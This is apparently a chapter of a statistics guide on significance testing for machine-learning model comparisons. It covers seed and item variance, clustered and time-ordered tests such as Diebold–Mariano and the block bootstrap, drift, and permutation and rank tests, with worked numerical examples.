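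The best version of Atom-JEPA had an average error of 0.334 across the nine properties on this test set, compared with 0.372 for a rival model, CKERMT. The standard deviations between runs were only 0.002 and 0.003, so the gap is far too large to come from variation between training runs. The paired test could show whether the gap would hold for other molecules, which the unpaired test can't do.

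Pairing by fold changes the conclusion of another comparison in the paper. Petersen and colleagues trained the same network with and without pretraining to predict a dielectric property of crystals. Pretraining lowered the mean error from 0.298 to 0.268, but the errors had standard deviations of 0.084 and 0.074 across five folds, because some folds were much harder than others. An unpaired test on these figures gives p = 0.57. Pretraining helped on all five folds, and the paired t-test gives p = 0.011. This p-value is too small because the folds share training data, but the Nadeau–Bengio correction would raise it only to about 0.04.

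### Combining the two errors

A paired test on items compares two trained models, and another run of the same methods could give a different result. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference to accuracy, about 5 per cent of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 0.05 level. Significant differences were more common than this on nq, a question-answering benchmark, and less common on HellaSwag. A paired test on items can therefore correctly find that one model is better than another even when the same method produced both.

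This happens because a training seed can shift a model's results on many items at once. When a language model answers each question with separate randomness, the effects largely average out over a long test, but a bad training run lowers the whole score, and adding items does not average out that effect.

A claim about methods and new items has to include both sources of error, as the standard error in *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes*, the November 2026 protein paper, does. With its two models relabelled A and B, the formula is

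SE² = S_d²/n + S_A²/k_A + S_B²/k_B

The first term comes from the differences on the n items, after averaging each method's scores over its seeds. The other two are the seed terms of Welch's test, with k_A and k_B runs. The formula therefore pairs the items but not the runs. The degrees of freedom come from an extended Welch–Satterthwaite equation:

ν = SE⁴ / [(S_d²/n)²/(n − 1) + (S_A²/k_A)²/(k_A − 1) + (S_B²/k_B)²/(k_B − 1)]

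The formula slightly overestimates the standard error because noise that affects a single item in a single run contributes to both the variance across items and the variance between runs.

For A and B, the first term is about 5.0 squared points if the single pair of runs is typical, though averaging over five seeds would probably lower it somewhat. Each of the other two terms is 0.625/5 = 0.125. The standard error is therefore √5.25, or 2.3 points, with about 200 degrees of freedom. The 95 per cent interval for A's advantage runs from about −3.5 to 5.5 points, and more seeds would barely narrow it, because the items contribute 95 per cent of the variance.

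The change is larger for method D, which differed from A in Welch's test (p = 0.009). If A and D disagree on about as many items as A and B do, the combined standard error for their 1.5-point gap is also about 2.3 points. This gives t = 0.7, which is weak evidence that A would beat D on new items.

Training seeds can also contribute more variance than test items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested three training runs on 1,000 items, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If two recipes varied this much and had three runs each, the variance of the difference between their mean scores would include about 13 squared points from seeds and about 4 from items, even without pairing.

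In the protein study, the researchers tested whether adding any of three components to their base model changed its error by more than 5 per cent. On one of the two experimental measurements, they could rule out such a change for the 313 proteins with a stable shape, but two groups of 42 proteins each were too small for them to do so.

Their check on the formula compared three of the base model's seeds with the other two and found no difference. This mainly tests the seed terms. The first term is meant to capture a method's lasting advantages on particular proteins, and neither group had such an advantage because both came from the same method. Repeating the check for all ten ways of splitting five seeds into three and two would have made it more informative.

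*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a similar check for a paired comparison of a language model before and after further training. Kaplan compared two independent sets of answers from one unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. Most of the test questions come in six paraphrases. Answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated, so Kaplan counts each original question as one item.

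### When rivals publish only averages

A paired test needs both models' results on each item, and published tables rarely include item-level results. An unpaired test on accuracies needs only the scores and the numbers of items, and Miller notes that unpaired tests work even if the papers used different random subsets of the questions. If the two models' results are positively correlated, as they usually are, the unpaired standard error is too large. A significant difference is therefore still convincing, but a non-significant one may only mean that the test was too weak.

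This applies only to standard errors that measure variation between items, because pairing by item would not reduce a spread over seeds.

Researchers can also estimate the paired standard error by assuming a correlation ρ between the models' results:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B

The standard error of the gap between A and B would be 4.4 points with a correlation of 0, 3.1 with 0.5 and 1.4 with 0.9. The actual correlation is 0.74, which gives 2.2. Wang found that on many language-model benchmarks the paired standard error of a gap is close to the standard error of one model's score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5. This rule of thumb would give 3.1 points for A and B, which is too high because they agree unusually often. The rule is more useful for a quick check than for deciding a close comparison.

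The averages also limit how often two models can have disagreed. With 149 and 147 right out of 200, A and B must disagree on between 2 and 104 items, so the paired standard error lies between 0.7 and 5.1 points. That range is too wide to be much use. But whatever the overlap, the exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05 when two models' totals differ by five items or fewer, because even a 5 to 0 split of the disagreements gives 0.06. On a test of 200 items, a single-run lead of 2.5 points or less therefore can't be significant at the 5% level.

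The best solution is to get the missing results. Wang's study was possible because several benchmarks publish every model's result on every question, and Wang urges others to do the same. Otherwise, researchers can rerun the rival model if its code is available. Petersen and colleagues did this for CKERMT, whose published results did not include errors for individual folds. The average errors from their rerun agreed closely with the published ones.

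## Time-ordered splits and tests for time-ordered errors

When the team paired A's and B's results item by item, the gap had a standard error of 2.2 points. That figure is right only if the 200 loss differences are independent and come from the same unchanging distribution. Test items in date order often break both assumptions, because items from the same week resemble each other and the mix of items changes over the months.

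### Items that arrive together

Chemists working on a drug tend to make molecules similar to the best ones they have found so far, as Wallach and Heifets (2017) point out in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*. A week's new compounds may therefore be variants of one structure, and a model that mispredicts one will probably mispredict others.

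Pairing cancels the effect of a week that is hard for both models, but not that of a week that is easier for one than for the other. If model A handles a new family of compounds well and model B does not, A will do better on several items in the same week, and the loss differences within that week will be correlated.

The effect on the standard error depends on the size of the batches, and the earlier formula for correlated repeats carries over to correlated items. Let σ² be the variance of a single loss difference, m the number of items in a batch and ρ the correlation between any two differences in the same batch. If the batches are independent of each other, the variance of the mean over all n items is

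(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The effective sample size is 200/2.8, or about 71, meaning the 200 items hold about as much information about the gap as 71 independent items would. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.7 points.

A paired t-test that ignored the correlation would find a significant difference between two equally accurate models in about 24 per cent of experiments instead of 5 per cent. McNemar's test has the same weakness because it assumes that each disagreement between the models is independent of the others.

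Even a weak correlation matters when batches are large. With 100 items per batch and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about six times what the usual formula gives. Collecting more items from the same weeks doesn't help much. If the team had 100 items a week instead of ten, with the same correlation of 0.2, the standard error would fall only from 3.7 to 3.2 points. Ten times as many weeks, with ten items in each, would bring it down to 1.2. The correlation also raises the earlier estimate of how many years of items the team would need to detect a one-point gap, from 15 to about 42.

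### Testing on weekly averages

The simplest remedy is to average the loss differences within each week and run a one-sample t-test on the 20 weekly averages. The team does not need to know ρ, because any correlation within weeks shows up as extra scatter between these averages.

The loss difference is A's error minus B's, so an item that only A gets right counts as −1 and an item that only B gets right counts as +1. Suppose the 20 disagreements between A and B were spread across the weeks as follows, with all disagreements in any one week favoring the same model.

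| Weeks | Total loss difference in each week (ten items) | Four-week total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, −1, 0, −4 | −5 |
| 5–8 | −3, 0, +1, 0 | −2 |
| 9–12 | +3, +1, 0, 0 | +4 |
| 13–16 | −2, −1, 0, 0 | −3 |
| 17–20 | 0, +3, +1, 0 | +4 |

The totals sum to −2 items in 200, which is A's one-point lead. The weekly figures have a standard deviation of 1.65 items in ten, or 16.5 points, so the standard error is 16.5/√20 = 3.7 points. This standard error matches a within-week correlation of about 0.2. The t statistic is −0.27 with 19 degrees of freedom (p = 0.79), and the 95 per cent interval for A's advantage runs from −6.7 to 8.7 points. Adding the variance between seeds, as in the protein study's combined formula, leaves the standard error at 3.7.

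If the number of items varies from week to week, a plain average of weekly averages gives the small weeks too much weight. A clustered standard error avoids this:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_w (Σ_{i in w} (d_i − d̄))²]

Here d_i is the loss difference on item i and d̄ is the mean difference over all n items. The formula sums the deviations from d̄ within each week w, squares each weekly sum, and adds the squares. Deviations with the same sign within a week add up before they are squared, which is how the formula accounts for correlation. On the example it gives 3.6 points, slightly below 3.7 because it lacks the usual adjustment for having only 20 weeks. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage.

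Both calculations assume that the weeks are independent, which the table gives some reason to doubt. A's two best weeks are next to each other, and B's gains also come in neighbouring weeks. Longer blocks allow for this dependence but leave fewer units to test.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard error of the gap, in points | Cut-off for t | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
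| Item | 200 | 2.2 | 1.97 | 4.4 |
| Week | 20 | 3.7 | 2.09 | 7.7 |
| Two weeks | 10 | 4.1 | 2.26 | 9.4 |
| Four weeks | 5 | 4.7 | 2.78 | 12.9 |

The standard error grows because longer blocks also capture correlation between neighbouring weeks. The cut-off grows because five blocks give as rough an estimate of the spread as five seeds do. A block should be just long enough to contain most of the dependence. Before looking at the comparison, the team should choose the length from what it knows about the data, such as how long chemists usually work on one family of compounds.

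### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often compare forecasts of the same monthly or quarterly figures, and they usually handle the correlation differently. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, keeps the loss differences in date order, measures how strongly neighbouring values are correlated, and adjusts the standard error for that correlation. It works with any measure of loss, even when the two forecasters' errors are correlated with each other.

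For loss differences d₁ to d_T with mean d̄, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/T)

where ω̂² estimates the long-run variance:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂_{h−1})

γ̂_j = (1/T) × Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−j} − d̄), summed from t = j + 1 to T

Here γ̂₀ is the ordinary variance of the series, and γ̂_j is its autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between values j periods apart. Each autocovariance counts twice because the variance of a sum includes each pair of values twice. If the series has no autocorrelation, the true long-run variance equals the ordinary variance.

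Here h is the number of periods ahead that each forecast is made. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales four weeks ahead, every week. An unexpected strike will spoil all the forecasts already made for the weeks it affects, so the same event can affect errors less than four weeks apart. If the forecasts make the best use of the available information, errors four or more weeks apart are uncorrelated, and the sum can stop at lag h − 1.

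That reasoning applies to a forecaster who learns from each mistake. A model trained once and left unchanged for 20 weeks may repeat a mistake in every later week, so its loss differences can stay correlated well beyond lag h − 1. The team then has to choose the number of lags from the data or from knowledge of the subject, as it does with block length.

The test also requires the loss differences to be covariance stationary, which means that their mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same throughout the test period. They must also have short memory, which means that their autocorrelation decays fast enough for the long-run variance to be finite. These conditions apply only to the loss differences. House prices may rise for years and both models' errors may grow with them, as long as the loss differences still meet both conditions.

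In long series, the DM statistic approximately follows a normal distribution when the two forecasts are equally accurate. In short series it exceeds the normal cut-offs too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed the standard correction in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

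For the 20 weekly averages with h = 1, the corrected test gives exactly the earlier t of −0.27. With h = 1 there are no autocovariances to add, so the correction always turns the Diebold–Mariano test into the ordinary one-sample t-test on the series. With h = 2, the team adds the lag-one autocovariance. In squared items, γ̂₀ is 2.59 and γ̂₁ is 0.99, a correlation of 0.38 between neighbouring weeks. The long-run variance is 2.59 + 2 × 0.99 = 4.57, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. The correction factor is 0.92, and the corrected statistic is −0.19, equivalent to a standard error of 5.2 points. Two-week blocks gave a different standard error, 4.1 points, so 20 weeks are too few to measure the correlation between weeks precisely.

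The forecasting benchmark *TSPP* (Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues, 2023) instead trains each model several times with its best settings and compares two models with an unpaired t-test on their average losses. Like Cortesi and colleagues' test on share-price volatility, this test does not account for the dependence between dates. The printed formula also divides the combined standard deviation by K, the number of runs, instead of √K. For the five seeds of A and B, this error would raise t from the correct 2.0 to 4.5 and lower the p-value from 0.08 to 0.002.

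### Short series and nearly identical models

The estimated long-run variance can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate. If the formula included every lag up to T − 1, the estimate would equal the square of the summed deviations from the mean, divided by T. Those deviations always sum to zero, so the estimate would be zero too. Estimates from short series with many lags are close to zero and can fall below it.

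The Diebold-Mariano test's estimate of long-run variance is often negative when the sample is small and forecasts are made several periods ahead, although Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated equally accurate forecasts. With forecasts six periods ahead, the estimate was negative about 20 per cent of the time for 16 observations, more than 40 per cent for eight, and rarely for 64. The short samples are realistic, since several published economic studies had used the test at horizons of six or more with fewer than 25 observations.

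The original advice was to treat a negative variance estimate as zero. The statistic then becomes infinite, and a two-sided test declares a difference however small the gap is. Treating every such case as non-significant avoids these false positives but reduces power. In the simulations, a version by Coroneo and Iacone performed best for forecasts several periods ahead. Its estimate of the long-run variance is based on the slow fluctuations in the series and cannot be negative. Its cut-offs depend on how many of those fluctuations it includes. For a team with 12 monthly scores and forecasts six months ahead, it is a better choice than the original test.

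Another problem arises when two models make almost the same predictions, for example because one is the other plus a few useless inputs. The mean loss difference and its variance are then both close to zero, and their ratio can behave erratically. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic, so researchers can use the test without first checking whether the models overlap. This matters in machine learning, where many proposed methods are small modifications of existing ones.

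### The block bootstrap

The area under the ROC curve is not defined for a single item, so it gives no series of loss differences. A block bootstrap can still estimate the standard error of the difference between two models on such a measure.

An ordinary bootstrap resamples single items as if they were independent, and gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for A and B. A block bootstrap instead draws stretches of consecutive weeks with all their items. With four-week blocks, there are 17 possible stretches (weeks 1–4, 2–5 and so on). The team draws five of them with replacement, joins them into a new 20-week test set, and recalculates both models' scores on it. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the standard deviation of the resulting gaps as the standard error. Each resample must keep both models' results for an item together, or it loses the benefit of pairing.

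For A and B this gives 4.8 points, close to the 4.7 from the t-test on four-week blocks. But the middle 95 per cent of the resampled gaps would give an interval extending roughly 9 points either side of the estimate, compared with 12.9 for the t-test. The t-test allows for the spread being estimated from only five blocks' worth of data, and the simple bootstrap interval does not. Colas and colleagues found the same weakness in bootstrap tests on a few seeds. With a short test period, a t-test on block averages is safer for any measure that can be averaged, and the bootstrap is most useful for measures that cannot.

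### Drift

All these methods correct for errors that aren't independent. They don't help if the population changes, which is usually called drift. The inputs may change, as when a shop starts selling to a new country, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may change, as when a new tax alters what a house of a given size is worth.

With a random split, training and test items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark for tabular data, uses fraud detection to illustrate when this is appropriate. An analyst who wants to find fraud among past transactions can split them at random, even if they are related, because the cases she has to judge come from the same historical pool as her training cases. Another analyst may use the same records to stop fraud in new transactions, but he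 needs a time split because his model will face transactions from after its training ended.

A later date does not guarantee that a test item differs much from the training data. Wallach and Heifets cite work by Kearnes and colleagues, who found that many molecules in time-split test sets were near-duplicates of training molecules. A model can do well on such a test set by memorising, and its score then depends on how many near-duplicates the test period contains.

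Drift can also violate the Diebold–Mariano test's assumption that the loss difference is stationary. In the example, A leads by three points over the first ten weeks and trails by one over the last ten. This could easily be chance, because the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about seven points. But if A really were better early on and B later, the mean loss difference would not be constant and the assumption would fail.

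In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) examine how the standard test behaves when the mean difference in accuracy drifts over time. The test measures deviations from the overall mean, so it treats a slow change in the mean as noise with very long autocorrelation. As the series gets longer, the estimated long-run variance grows without limit, so the false-positive rate falls towards zero and the test can miss real differences in average accuracy. To correct this, they subtract a local average, calculated from nearby dates, before estimating the variance. The modified test has the right false-positive rate in long series whether or not the mean drifts.

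Whether to use the modified test depends on the claim. The test compares the forecasts' average accuracy over this particular test period. Drift is part of what is being measured, so it is correct to remove it from the noise. But the paper notes that two forecasts may be equally accurate over one period and not over another. A team that wants to know which model will do better next year should be less confident if the more accurate model changed during the test period, but the smaller standard error would make the team more confident.

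### Moving the cut-off date

The direct way to learn how results change from period to period is to repeat the whole experiment with other cut-off dates. A team with five years of data could train on the first three years and test on the next six months, then move the cut-off forward six months at a time, retraining and testing on a new period each time.

The resulting scores are still not independent. If each training set contains all the data before its cut-off, the later training sets contain the earlier ones. With cut-offs after 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the data, the earliest training set makes up three-quarters of the latest, which also includes data used for testing at the two earlier cut-offs. The later models also have more training data, so a change in score may come from the longer training set or from the period. A training window of fixed length removes the difference in length,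 but the training sets can still overlap. For example, a two-year window moved forward by six months keeps 75 per cent of its dates. The Nadeau–Bengio correction does not directly apply, because it assumes random splits.

Few tabular benchmark data sets can be split by time. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 data sets from earlier benchmarks and found 53 that had no other faults but might drift because their records accumulated over time. Only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time split.

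The TabReD paper compared time splits with random splits on its own benchmark. For each data set, it used three time splits, made by sliding a window along the record, and three random splits with training and test sets of the same sizes. It trained four methods with 15 seeds on each split: a plain neural network, a network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs, XGBoost, and TabR, a network that looks up similar training examples before it predicts.

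The ranking depended on the kind of split. XGBoost's lead was smaller on later data. TabR beat the plain network on restaurant cooking times and home-insurance sales under random splits, but was slightly behind it on both in the benchmark's main results, which use time splits. Methods that rely on similar past cases, as TabR does, are most vulnerable when the test cases come from a later period, though this experiment can't establish that as the cause.

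Scores also varied more between seeds on the later data, most clearly for Moscow house prices, grocery delivery times and shoppers' use of discount offers. This is probably because models that make similar predictions on familiar cases can differ more on unfamiliar ones. A pilot experiment on a random split could therefore lead researchers to use far too few seeds.

Three windows with 15 seeds each give 45 scores per method, but only three test periods. An unpaired t-test that treats all 45 as independent would greatly overstate the evidence about new periods. It would be closer to right to average over seeds and run a paired test on the three differences between methods, one per period. With only two degrees of freedom, though, the mean difference would have to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of those differences to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

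BeyondArena extends the approach to a larger collection, comparing 11 methods on 142 data sets, some split randomly and some by time. For the time splits, it chooses a test horizon that suits the application and moves the cut-off back by that amount several times. It trains on everything before each cut-off and drops any split that would leave less than half of the data for training. This limit keeps the early models from having too little training data, but it also means that the training sets overlap heavily.

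*Beyond IID* uses a paired rank test across splits to decide whether one method is clearly best on a data set, provided there are more than three splits. With three or fewer, a method has to win every split. Neither rule accounts for the training data that the splits share. The second rule would be weak even if the splits were independent, because one of two equally good methods would still win all three splits a quarter of the time.

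The benchmark also shows that other properties of the data can look like an effect of time. Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that predict from a new table without further training, trailed tuned conventional methods on the data sets with time splits. But 57 per cent of those data sets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others, and the foundation models did poorly on large data sets in general. After the researchers accounted for size, the time split had no significant effect on the rank of the best foundation model. TabReD's comparison is more informative about the effect of time because it compares different splits of the same data set.

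### Choices made before the cut-off

Moving the cut-off changes the test period, but the ranking of models also depends on which earlier data researchers use for validation. TabReD uses the data from just before the test period.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test sets but chose the validation data at random from the whole period before the cut-off. Most methods improved, and those that look up similar training examples gained the most. The ranking of methods also moved closer to the ranking on data without drift. Part of TabReD's evidence against these lookup methods therefore came from its validation split.

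Cai and Ye argue that holding out the latest data leaves a gap between the training data and the test period, so the model never trains on the examples most similar to those in the test period. When they varied this gap while keeping the validation and test sets fixed, the models without a gap did better close to the cut-off. A second problem is that the validation set may differ less from the training data than the test set does, which favours settings that do not work well later. Random validation made results less stable, and they then designed a time-based split that performed about as well as random validation with less variation.

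BeyondArena found that validation splits that respected dates and groups gave better results on average than random ones, and that the ranking of methods was identical under both. This appears to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible if the gap causes the damage. BeyondArena divides the training period into intervals and holds out each in turn, so most of the models whose predictions it averages are still trained on the most recent data. In a results table, all seeds of a method usually share one validation split, so if that split suits one method better, extra seeds will reproduce the advantage.

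### Forecasts and the methods behind them

Moving the cut-off also changes what is being compared. A team that tests two frozen models on 20 weeks of data is comparing two sets of predictions. In 2015, 20 years after his own test appeared, Diebold similarly wrote that it compares forecasts, and he objected to its routine use for deciding which of two models better describes the economy. The test takes the forecasts as given and makes assumptions only about the loss differences, so it applies equally well to predictions from a neural network, a survey or a panel of experts.

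In a comment on his article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) observed that the test would have been far less successful if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because data on such forecasts are scarce. Most of its users want to compare models, but a model's forecasts also depend on how well its parameters were estimated. A large model may be closer to the truth than a small one and still forecast worse, because it has more parameters to estimate from the same data.

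Giacomini and White (2006) proposed comparing forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the procedure that estimates its parameters and the amount of data the procedure uses. The forecaster re-estimates each model as time passes, always on the same number of recent observations. Because this window does not grow, estimation error does not vanish, and the test compares the methods with that error included. If a large model is hard to estimate, the extra error raises its loss relative to the other model's.

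For the basic comparison, Giacomini and White's statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's, but the hypotheses differ, as the 2024 paper by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu explains. Under Giacomini and White's null hypothesis, the two methods have equal expected loss at every date. Under the alternative, one method has lower loss on average over the test period, and its advantage may vary. Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether information available at the time of a forecast could have predicted which method would do better.

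The running example doesn't fit this framework, because the team trained once. To fit it, the team would have to retrain A and B every week on, say, the latest two years of data, and use each pair of models only for the following week. The 20 weekly loss differences would then come from 20 training runs per method, so the ordinary test on weekly averages would account for variation from seeds. The result would apply only to A and B when retrained weekly on two years of data, not when trained on five years of data or retrained yearly. Because the training windows would still overlap almost completely, the test would provide little evidence about how the methods would compare on an unrelated set of training data.

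This design suits a team that will retrain regularly. The repeated training takes little compute for an economist's regression, but the amount can be prohibitive for a large neural network. Retraining monthly would require only five training runs per method over the 20 weeks. Loss differences from the same month would then come from the same pair of models, so the month would be the safer unit for the test.

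### When there is only one cut-off

Suppose A's true advantage over B varies between half-years with a standard deviation of two points. A half-year that favours A raises A's lead by the same amount in all 20 weeks. This shifts the mean but not the scatter between weeks, so none of the weekly t-test, the Diebold–Mariano test and the block bootstrap can detect it. For a claim about future half-years, the standard error would be √(3.7² + 2²), or 4.2 points. Testing on many more items from the same half-year would reduce the 3.7 points but not the two.

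The two points in that calculation are an assumption, and the team cannot estimate the true figure from one cut-off. They would need at least two periods to estimate the variation between periods, and even with three the estimate would be as rough as an estimate of the spread between training runs from three seeds. A single cut-off also fixes the training data. If the months just before it contained an unusual event, every model the team trains will have learned from that event, whatever its seed.

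When researchers lack several test periods, they sometimes train each model with several random seeds instead. Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, tested about 20 neural networks that predict whether a compound is toxic. They used five-fold cross-validation for random splits and for splits that separate compounds by core structure. They could not cross-validate their time split, so they trained each model with five seeds and called this "an equivalent estimate of variability".

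The two estimates are not equivalent, because a new seed changes neither the test compounds nor the training data. The spread over seeds could be smaller than the other estimate even if results on later compounds are less certain. In that benchmark, the best few methods often differed by less than three percentage points on the main measure, a correlation between predicted and true labels. Gaps of that size might well change with another cut-off date. Including a time split was still an improvement, since none of the 17 original papers that the benchmark re-examined had used one. Only two of those papers had reported a statistical test.

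Landrum and colleagues offer a partial substitute for time splits when a data set has no usable dates. They studied how late compounds differed from early ones in completed projects at the drug company Novartis. Late compounds tended, for example, to be larger and harder to make, and to form tighter clusters of similar molecules. Their program, SIMPD, searches for splits in which the training and test compounds differ in the same ways. On the Novartis projects, these simulated time splits generally predicted performance on the actual time split better than random splits did.

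The search produces up to 500 candidate splits per data set, so a researcher could test on several of them to see how sensitive a ranking is to the choice of late-looking compounds. But all the candidates rearrange the same molecules, and they imitate changes typical of past projects at one company. They would not represent a project that changes in an unusual way.

The remaining option is for the team to freeze A's and B's models now and score them on the next 20 weeks of items. This provides a second test period without further training, and the new items could not have influenced any of the team's choices. The models will be 20 weeks older than they were in the original test, so a fall in both scores would not be surprising. A change in the gap between them would be more informative, but with a standard error of 3.7 points in each period, it would have to exceed about ten points to be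 significant.

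## Distribution-free comparisons

The t-tests and the Diebold–Mariano test take their cut-offs from a t or normal distribution, which is risky with five scores per method or a few dozen test items. A distribution-free test takes its cut-off from the data. It computes a statistic, such as the difference in means, and recomputes it for rearrangements of the data that are equally likely under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the share of arrangements whose statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one.

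These tests do not assume normality, but they still require the data to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so that all arrangements are equally likely. Analysts usually justify exchangeability by assuming that the scores are independent draws from one distribution. Duplicated runs or related test items can therefore distort the results of these tests as badly as those of a t-test.

### Shuffling the method labels

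The permutation test for unpaired scores shuffles the method labels. Under its null hypothesis, both methods' scores come from the same distribution, with the same mean, spread and shape, so the labels are arbitrary.

There are 252 ways to label five of the ten scores "A" and the other five "B". In 32 of them the means differ by at least one point in either direction, so p is 32/252, or 0.127. The unpaired t-test gave 0.08.

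Ties account for much of the difference. Accuracies on 200 items move in half-point steps, and 20 of the 32 arrangements give a gap of exactly one point. Counting only the larger gaps would give a p-value of 12/252, or 0.048, and B would wrongly no longer be treated as tied with A. If a program stores the scores as fractions such as 0.745, rounding errors can hide some of the tied gaps and lower the p-value towards 0.048.

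Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. All ten scores come from the same 200 items, but shuffling the labels is still valid if an easy set of items raises all ten equally. If the items happen to suit A, however, its five scores are all high and the labels are not interchangeable, even if the methods are equally good on future items. The p-value from the permutation test on seeds therefore applies only to these 200 items, as does the t-test's.

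### Comparing ranks

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares each of A's scores with each of B's and counts A's wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A's score is higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons, equal in three and lower in three, for a total of 20.5. Of the 252 ways to assign the labels, 32 give a result at least this lopsided, so p is again 0.127.

| Comparison | Welch's t-test | Permutation test of means | Mann–Whitney test |
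|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.08 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| A and C | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| A and D | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

In all three tests, only D differs significantly from A. C's Mann–Whitney p-value is higher because its lowest scores, 70.0 and 70.5, lower its mean but affect the ranking no more than a score of 73 would.

The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is again that the two distributions are identical, but its statistic estimates how often a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, not the difference in means. The method that wins more often can have the lower mean. The Greek-language model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 in three training runs. Against a hypothetical rival recipe that always scored 75, the Greek recipe would win two-thirds of the comparisons, although its mean is 1.2 points lower. If that pattern continued over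 many runs, the Mann–Whitney test would favour the Greek recipe and a t-test would favour the rival.

### Flipping signs

For paired scores, the sign-flip test keeps the size of each difference and reverses its sign at random. Its null hypothesis is that each difference is as likely to be +d as −d, for every size d. In *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) describes the null as the two models being exchangeable on each item.

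The differences between A and B on the five seeds are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, with a mean of 1 point. Of the 32 sign patterns, four give a mean at least this far from zero. In these four, the non-zero differences all have the same sign, and the zero can take either sign without changing the mean. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 0.125, compared with 0.03 from the paired t-test.

The two tests disagree because A never did worse than B, and no sign pattern can be more extreme than that. The t-test judges how rare such consistent differences would be by assuming they are normally distributed, which five differences can't confirm. The same limit applies to A's lead over D, where A wins on all five seeds but the sign-flip p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

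The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, so one very large difference has less influence. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so it can reject the null when they are skewed, even if their mean is zero. For A and B, the test drops the zero difference. The other four are all positive, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. A program that uses a normal approximation would report about 0.06, so with few pairs it is worth checking that the software calculates the exact value.

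The sign test checks only whether positive and negative differences are equally likely, regardless of their size. For right-or-wrong scores, it is the same as McNemar's test. All non-zero differences between such scores have the same size, so the sign-flip test gives the same exact p-value.

### The smallest p-value available

With few arrangements, a very small p-value is impossible. In a two-sided test with groups of equal size, the smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of arrangements, because the most extreme arrangement has a mirror image that is equally extreme.

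| Repeats per method, or number of pairs | Unpaired: arrangements | Unpaired: smallest p | Paired: arrangements | Paired: smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

An unpaired permutation or Mann–Whitney test needs at least four repeats per method to reach p < 0.05, and a sign-flip or signed-rank test needs at least six pairs. Ties and zeros can raise these minimums. If a test could not have reached significance, its non-significant result is not evidence for or against a difference between the methods.

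In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of network attacks on traffic from one year and tested them on traffic from another, with three seeds per configuration. They reported no significance tests between seeds because the p-value of a paired rank test on three seeds can't go below 0.25. That was reasonable, but they called a difference in score "practically significant" if it exceeded 0.05, which they describe as roughly one standard deviation between seeds. If two equally good methods have independent, normal scores, their three-seed means will differ by more than one standard deviation in about 22 per cent of experiments.

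They used a binomial test to evaluate a method for choosing models without labelled data. The method chose a useless model in six of 12 trials, compared with the one in 16 expected by chance (p < 0.001). The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the 12 trials are independent, and all 12 reuse the same two years of traffic.

A sign test across data sets also has a smallest possible p-value, which depends on the number of data sets. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara, 2026) compared a random forest with TabFM, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, using the same chemical descriptors for both. TabFM did better on all seven data sets, so the sign test gave a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016, the smallest possible with seven. This shows that TabFM was consistently better, but not that the gain was large.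 For solubility alone, the gain was not significant on the small test set but was significant on 6,954 molecules from another source.

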